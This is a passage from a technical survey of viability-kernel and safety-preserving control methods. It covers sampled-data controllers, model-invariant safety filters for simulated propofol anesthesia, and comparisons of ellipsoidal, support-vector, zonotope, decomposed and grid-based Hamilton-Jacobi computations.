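The distance argument assumes that the controller knows the state at every instant and can change the input at any time. But digital controllers measure the state periodically and hold the input constant between measurements. For this reason, Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, call such continuous-time policies impossible to implement.

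They show the difference with a Y-shaped safe set. The state falls at unit speed, and the control can move it sideways at up to unit speed. The right arm of the Y slopes at 45°, so a state low in that arm must move left at nearly full speed to stay inside. If the controller must hold that input for two time units, the state crosses the stem and leaves the safe set on the far side before the next sample. A continuous-time controller would stop the sideways motion once the state reached the stem.

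Their solution treats the held input as an extra state variable that stays constant during a sampling period. The algorithm finds all pairs of state and input for which no disturbance can drive the system out of the safe set within one period. Each state in these pairs has at least one safe constant input. Repeating the step N times gives a set that is safe for N periods. Another computation treats the control as a disturbance to find the states from which the system will stay in this set for one period whatever the input. In these states the controller can use any input, and elsewhere it must choose from the inputs paired with the current state. The controller therefore intervenes before the system reaches the boundary, and it often still has a range of inputs to choose from.

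The ellipsoidal version of this algorithm worked on an example with three state variables, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The guarantee covered 3 seconds, and the simulated system stayed safe for as long as the team ran it. But the method can reject safe states. An ellipsoid also sometimes shrank to nothing even though the true kernel was not empty, and the team then tried another direction.

In *Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems*, Mitchell, Yeh and colleagues (2016) used a related method to filter a human pilot's commands to a simulated quadrotor. Their model had six state variables and was partly nonlinear. They accounted for the error of the linear approximation with a bounded disturbance and limited the tilt to 0.15 radians (about 9°), which addressed the main weakness of the earlier quadrotor test. The offline computation took about 15 seconds for each of 15 combinations of model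 and constraint set. Checking a command took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1-second sampling period. During a 20-second flight, the filter reduced the pilot's tilt commands between 6 and 12 seconds, when the vehicle risked drifting out of bounds, and later let a larger command through. The method relies on a backup controller that had been stable in experiments, but nobody had proved that the controller would remain safe indefinitely. The method also ignores feedback delays and errors in the measured state.

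### Patients who respond differently

Another difficulty in anesthesia is that patients differ in how strongly and how quickly they respond to each dose, so the model's error grows with the dose. The bound on the disturbance v, however, is the same for every state and dose. A bound large enough to cover the most unusual patient at the highest dose may leave no safe states.

Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, in *Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control*, replaced the disturbance with a finite list of patient models,

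$$\dot x=A_ix+\alpha_iBu,\qquad \alpha_i>0.$$

Each model has its own dynamics and its own sensitivity to the drug, but the drug enters the blood in all of them. The team computed a viability kernel for each model and took their intersection, which they call the model-invariant viability kernel. At any state in the intersection, each model has a safe input, but these inputs could differ between models. Yousefi and colleagues argue that they do not, because the forced input minimises pᵀα_iBu, and the positive factor α_i does not change which input is the minimiser.

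The formula therefore gives the same input for every model, but that input may not keep every model safe. Suppose ẏ = u with |u| ≤ 1, and a height h must stay below 1 for one time unit. In one model ḣ = 1 + y, and in the other ḣ = 1 − y. (A third state variable that never changes can supply the 1, so both models have the required form.) From y = 0 and h = 0.4, the input −1 keeps the first height at or below 0.9, and the input +1 does the same for the second. But if both models receive the same input, their heights add up to 0.8 + 2t, which reaches 2.8 at t = 1, so at least one height passes 1. The general theorem therefore fails, although anesthesia is an easier case because more drug raises the drug level in every model.

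The team simulated propofol anesthesia using models of 15 patients aged 20 to 29. The goal was to keep an index of depth of hypnosis between 40 and 60, on a scale where 100 means awake. The team computed the safety input from one randomly chosen model and applied the method to all 15, then repeated this with another model. All 15 simulated patients stayed within the limits both times. The team assumed that every drug concentration could be measured and that the drug acted without delay.

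Propofol also lowers blood pressure. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, designed a safety system that limits the fall to 50%. In this case a shared safe input exists, because the limits that matter are all upper limits and stopping the pump is the safest choice in every model. But the system was too cautious when it had to be safe for every model on the list. Most of the simulated patients could not then be anesthetized within the limit, because the most sensitive patient's kernel restricted the dose for everyone. All of them could be when the system used each patient's own model.

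The remedy was to discard models during the operation. If a model's predicted fall in blood pressure differs from the measured fall by more than 17 percentage points, the system drops that model and recomputes the intersection. With this change, all the simulated patients could be put to sleep within the limit. The threshold was the largest prediction error among the ten patients behind the models. Every simulated patient came from the same list, so the system could never discard the right model, but a real patient may match none of the models. Yousefi and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Yousefi's 2018 thesis, *Safety-preserving control of systems with multiplicative model uncertainty*, extended the approach to safety variables that cannot be measured, such as the drug concentration in the blood.

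Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues, in *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, compared safety-preserving control with two rivals on 44 simulated patients. One was model predictive control. The other was a reference governor, which changes the target given to the ordinary controller instead of changing the dose directly. All three methods kept every patient within limits on drug concentration and blood pressure, but they differed in how quickly they put patients to sleep:

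| Method | Mean induction time | Longest induction time | Mean drug used for induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference governor | 7.1 min | 30.9 min | 19.2 ml |
| Safety-preserving control | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 17.2 ml |
| Model predictive control | 4.3 min | 7.2 min | 15.8 ml |

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues considered 31 minutes clinically unacceptable, and even 7 to 12 minutes a potential problem because it could delay surgery. Model predictive control was fastest, but it used a slightly different underlying controller from the other two methods, so its handling of the limits may not explain the whole difference. It also made the infusion rate oscillate in some patients when they reached a limit, while the other methods mostly kept the rate smooth. In a harder test, the simulated patient cleared the drug slowly and then received a strong surgical stimulus. Safety-preserving control responded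 by rapidly increasing the dose, but its infusion rate oscillated at the limit. Model predictive control gave less drug, and the reference governor gave an overdose.

The comparison tested the safety methods only in simulation. Clinicians had evaluated the ordinary controller underlying two of these methods in more than 100 cases. It anesthetized patients fast enough, but some needed treatment for low blood pressure.

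## What is gained and lost against grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi methods

In their 2012 paper, Kaynama and colleagues computed one viability kernel with both methods. The system was a Boeing 747 cruising at 40,000 feet, with four state variables: changes in speed along and across the body, pitch rate and pitch angle. The safe set was an ellipsoid that allowed changes of about 10 m/s in forward speed and 5° in pitch. The aircraft had to stay in this set for 2 seconds, and the elevator could move 13.3° either way.

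The ellipsoid algorithm took about 10 minutes with 8 directions and 400 intervals. On the same computer, the HJ method took 5.4 hours on a grid with 45 nodes per dimension, about 32 times as long, and used much more memory. Halving the grid spacing would have raised the time to at least 86 hours. In the team's plots, the ellipsoidal set lies inside the grid-based one and is visibly smaller. The team did not report either volume, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy was lost.

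The second example used seven state variables to model a patient receiving rocuronium. A grid at the same resolution would have 45³ times as many nodes as the grid for the aircraft. If the time per node stayed the same, the grid computation would take about 56 years. The ellipsoid algorithm took 986 seconds for a 30-minute operation, divided into 90 steps of 20 seconds.

Only 15 of the 30 random directions gave a nonempty ellipsoid. The algorithm can lose an ellipsoid even when safe states exist, so a failed direction doesn't show that the kernel is small. The clinical limits applied only to the drug's effect, which left the safe set unbounded in the other six dimensions. The team therefore used typical values of the other variables to choose a bounded ellipsoid inside it. Every state in the result is safe for the model, but without a grid computation to compare against, nobody could tell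 how many safe states were missing.

### Polytopes, ellipsoids and support vectors

The missing check requires a second set that is guaranteed to contain the whole kernel. Maidens and colleagues obtained one with support vectors and compared this approach with polytopes and ellipsoids on discrete-time linear systems.

Polytopes give the exact kernel if the safe set and the input set are also polytopes, but the recursion needs both sums and intersections. Sums are easy when the computer stores a polytope's corners, and intersections are easy when it stores the faces, but converting between the two is slow. In the worst case, each sum also multiplies the number of corners by the number of corners of the input set.

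The support-vector method does not store a shape at all. For a convex set A and a direction ℓ, the support function gives how far A extends in that direction:

$$\sigma_A(\ell)=\max_{x\in A}\ \ell^{T}x.$$

A support vector is a point of A where this maximum occurs. The support function of a sum is the sum of the support functions, and a linear map only changes the direction in which to evaluate the function. For intersections the rule is

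$$\sigma_{A\cap B}(\ell)=\min_{w}\big\{\sigma_A(\ell-w)+\sigma_B(w)\big\}.$$

In the quarter-turn example, A is the rectangle |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 2, and B is the same rectangle on its side. In the direction (1, 1), the best split is w = (0, 1). A extends 1 in the direction (1, 0) and B extends 1 in the direction (0, 1), so the intersection extends 2 in the direction (1, 1). The support vectors of A in the direction (1, 0) form the edge x₁ = 1, and those of B in the direction (0, 1) form the edge x₂ = 1. These edges cross at (1, 1), a corner of the true kernel.

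Applying the rule round by round would make the number of evaluations grow exponentially with the number of steps. Maidens and colleagues instead combined all the rounds into one convex optimisation with a vector w for each step, which has nd unknowns for a system with d state variables and n steps. Solving it for one direction gives a point on the boundary of the true kernel and a hyperplane that touches the kernel but doesn't cross it.

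With linear dynamics and convex constraints, the kernel is convex, so it contains the smallest convex set around the computed points and lies inside the region enclosed by the flat boundaries. Using more directions brings these inner and outer sets closer together. Error does not build up from step to step, because the method never replaces an intermediate set with a simpler one.

Maidens and colleagues first compared the methods on a double integrator over 40 steps:

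| Method | Directions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | not needed | 1.65 s |
| Ellipsoids | 5 | 105.4 s |
| Ellipsoids | 20 | 279.7 s |
| Support vectors | 5 | 27.6 s |
| Support vectors | 20 | 55.9 s |

The polytope method's time is not strictly comparable with the other two, because its safe set was a square and theirs was a disc. Still, with only two state variables there was little reason to use anything but polytopes, because the exact kernel had just 34 corners. The support vector approximation was rough with 5 directions but could be made as accurate as desired by adding more, while adding ellipsoids improved the ellipsoidal approximation less.

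The order changed when the team lengthened the system into a chain of integrators, in which each state variable is the integral of the next. The polytope method became infeasible above four state variables. In a test that included systems with dozens of state variables, the running times of the other two methods appeared to grow only polynomially.

That test measured the time to compute one ellipsoid or 2d support vectors, one in each direction along every axis. But 2d points describe a high-dimensional set poorly. If the kernel were a ball, their convex hull would fill 64% of it in two dimensions, 1.7% in six and about two parts in a hundred billion in twenty, whereas a single ellipsoid would describe it exactly. The time per direction grows slowly with dimension, but the number of directions needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially. Support vectors are therefore most useful when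 the designer cares about a few particular directions.

The two larger applications show this. One modeled propofol in an 11-year-old child weighing 35 kg, using three variables for drug concentrations in different tissues and three for a half-minute delay. The computation covered a 90-minute operation in quarter-minute steps and took 693 seconds for 18 directions. Starting states with little drug in the slowly filling tissues were not viable. Maidens and colleagues concluded that a large initial dose is important before the infusion rate is limited. They proposed using the kernel as an alarm, with the system switching to a fallback mode if the patient's state left the kernel.

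The other application was a rod heated at one end, with the temperatures at 20 points as the state variables. The computation took 425 seconds for 120 directions, which lay in ten planes, each spanned by the temperatures at two neighbouring points. The inner and outer sets nearly coincided in those planes but were further apart in others, such as the plane of the two end temperatures. Both sets were narrower at points further from the heater, where the control has less effect.

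Other methods for high-dimensional kernels were much slower. Maidens and colleagues cite a simulated-annealing method, a form of random search, that took 22 minutes to find each boundary point for a chain of ten integrators.

Despite these results, the safety-preserving controller used ellipsoids, which already handled continuous time, disturbances and control synthesis. According to the controller paper by Kaynama and colleagues, nobody had yet extended the support-vector method to any of the three.

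### What the theorem allows and what the algorithm delivers

The theorem that builds the kernel from short reachability steps is much more general than the ellipsoid algorithm:

| | Theorem | Ellipsoid algorithm | HJ method on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | any with bounded speed on K | linear | nonlinear |
| Safe set | any shape | one ellipsoid | almost any shape |
| Accuracy | approaches the kernel as the intervals shrink | some loss at every intersection | improves with a finer grid |
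| Test for the infinite-horizon kernel | the set lies inside its own reachable set | no general test | the computed values stop changing |
| State variables | no limit | 12 in the quadrotor test | five or six |

The restriction to linear systems comes from the reachability tools. In 2013, Maidens and colleagues called scalable reachability for nonlinear systems an open problem. If someone solved it, the solution could be used with the theorem to compute viability kernels, provided that the new sets were also easy to intersect. Until then, the designer of a nonlinear system has to linearise it and treat the error as a disturbance, as in the test with the human pilot.

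The restriction to ellipsoidal limits excludes many allowed states because most engineering limits are separate ranges for each variable, which form a box. The largest ellipsoid in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. The algorithm loses the rest before the first reachability step. Maidens and colleagues also replaced the propofol model's box with an ellipsoid. The original limits allowed a blood concentration between 1 and 6 and a concentration between 0 and 10 in the slow tissues. When the slow tissues are at 1, the ellipsoid allows a blood concentration between 2 and 5 at most, and some of the states it excludes may be safe.

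Both HJ computations and the ellipsoid algorithm accumulate error over a long horizon. A finer grid reduces the HJ error, if the computer has enough memory for it, but shorter time intervals are not guaranteed to reduce the ellipsoid algorithm's error.

Knowing when to stop the recursion is also difficult. In discrete time, once the set stops changing, the control can keep the system in it forever. Kaynama and colleagues point out that this need not be true in continuous time, even for the exact recursion. The state may leave the set between two checks, though the margin still keeps it within K. For the ellipsoid algorithm, the only test is the sufficient condition from the controller paper, and a permanent guarantee may exist even if no ellipsoid meets that condition.

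Besides being faster, the ellipsoidal method always under-approximates the viability kernel, whatever the interval length or number of directions. A coarse ellipsoidal approximation is therefore small but contains only safe states. A standard grid computation approaches the kernel as the grid becomes finer, but on a particular grid its error can fall on either side of the boundary, so the computed set may include unsafe states.

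### Splitting the system so that a grid fits

Kaynama and Oishi also tried keeping the grid but reducing its dimension. In *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013), they divided a linear system into smaller subsystems and ran an HJ method on each. Two three-dimensional grids need far fewer nodes than one six-dimensional grid.

Combining the results is safe only if the subsystems don't need the same input for different purposes. Suppose that

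$$\dot x_1=x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2-u,\qquad |u|\le 1,$$

and both variables must stay between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), the first subsystem is safe with u = −1 and the second with u = +1. Each subsystem passes its own test, but no single input keeps both within their limits. Combining the two kernels would give a set that is too large.

Kaynama and Oishi therefore changed coordinates so that all the control acts on one subsystem, whose motion does not depend on the other. The controlled subsystem still affects the uncontrolled one, and the method treats this effect as a disturbance. The method computes a viability kernel for the controlled subsystem and finds the states of the uncontrolled subsystem that stay safe whatever the controlled one does inside its kernel. Any state from the first set combined with any state from the second is safe for the whole system.

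They tested this on a cart carrying two inverted pendulums, with four state variables. The full grid computation took 1,098 seconds. The split one took 4.27 seconds, and its result covered 74% of the full one's volume. In a second test, with six state variables and 151 nodes per dimension, the split computation took an hour and about 350 megabytes of memory. The full grid would have needed about 380 terabytes just for storage. The safe set in that test included the union of a ball and a box, a nonconvex shape that the ellipsoid algorithm could not have represented.

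However, the change of coordinates does not exist for every system. It works best when some variables change much faster than others, and the six-variable system was built that way. The safe set must also separate into one part for each subsystem in the new coordinates, and Kaynama and Oishi chose limits that met this condition in both tests. Finally, the uncontrolled subsystem has to stay safe on its own. If it is unstable, its safe set keeps shrinking as the horizon grows, even when the control could have stabilised the whole system.

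### Later methods and present limits

The loss at each intersection disappears if the algorithm does not intersect anything. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019), in *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling*, achieved this with zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors gᵢ, called generators:

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\ \Big|\ -1\le\lambda_i\le 1\Big\}.$$

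Two perpendicular generators in the plane give a rectangle, and more generators give a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal. The user chooses the directions of the generators, and a single convex optimisation finds the centre and the lengths. The optimisation requires the zonotope to fit inside the safe set at every step as the dynamics carry it forward. For box-shaped limits, this means that the zonotope's extent along each axis must stay within the permitted range.

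The optimiser also chooses how the input depends on the state's position within the zonotope. For a double integrator, it found no safe set without this dependence. A mass moving quickly towards a limit has to brake harder than one moving slowly, so a fixed sequence of inputs can't keep both safe. A further term gives the controller a range of safe inputs instead of one. In the same example, this term widened the choice of inputs late in the run without changing the set of safe states.

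The main test was a partly nonlinear quadrotor model with six state variables, based on the one from the 2016 pilot filter. The algorithm took just over 5 minutes for a horizon of 2 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues reported that, with twice the horizon and half the time step, it produced a much larger safe set than ellipsoids had in roughly the same computing time. They had also widened the permitted tilt and thrust, so the change of shape may not explain all of the difference. But they suspected that most of the improvement came from representing the rectangular limits exactly, which is plausible given how little of a box an ellipsoid can fill.

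The zonotope method works only in discrete time, so it does not check what happens between steps, and the 2019 version requires box-shaped constraints. Its optimisation problem grows with the length of the horizon. The result also depends on the choice of generators. Of the 48 in the quadrotor test, only 11 ended up with a significant length, and adding 52 random ones did not help. Viability computations were also still limited to much smaller systems than reachability computations, which by then could handle linear systems with thousands of state variables.

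Grid-based methods have improved more slowly. In 2012, Kaynama and colleagues considered them impractical above three or four state variables. The 2026 dissertation on robot navigation puts the limit at five or six. With 45 nodes per dimension, even a computer with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only one more variable.

Neural-network solvers keep the HJ equation but replace the grid with a network that estimates V, the smallest safety margin along the best trajectory. Training adjusts the network to reduce its violations of the equation at sampled states. Without a value stored at every grid node, memory need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. But a small average training error does not limit the error at any particular state, so the network may assign a positive margin to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

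A proven bound on the error would solve this. If the estimate were never wrong by more than ε, every state with an estimated margin of at least ε would be safe. Testing random states is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 independent random states from the computed set all stay safe, one can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the set would fail the same test, but not which states would fail. The result also depends on the disturbances tested, because a state that stays safe in random wind may not stay safe in the worst permitted wind. For a linear model, the ellipsoid method's guarantee covers every state in the computed set and every disturbance within the bound.
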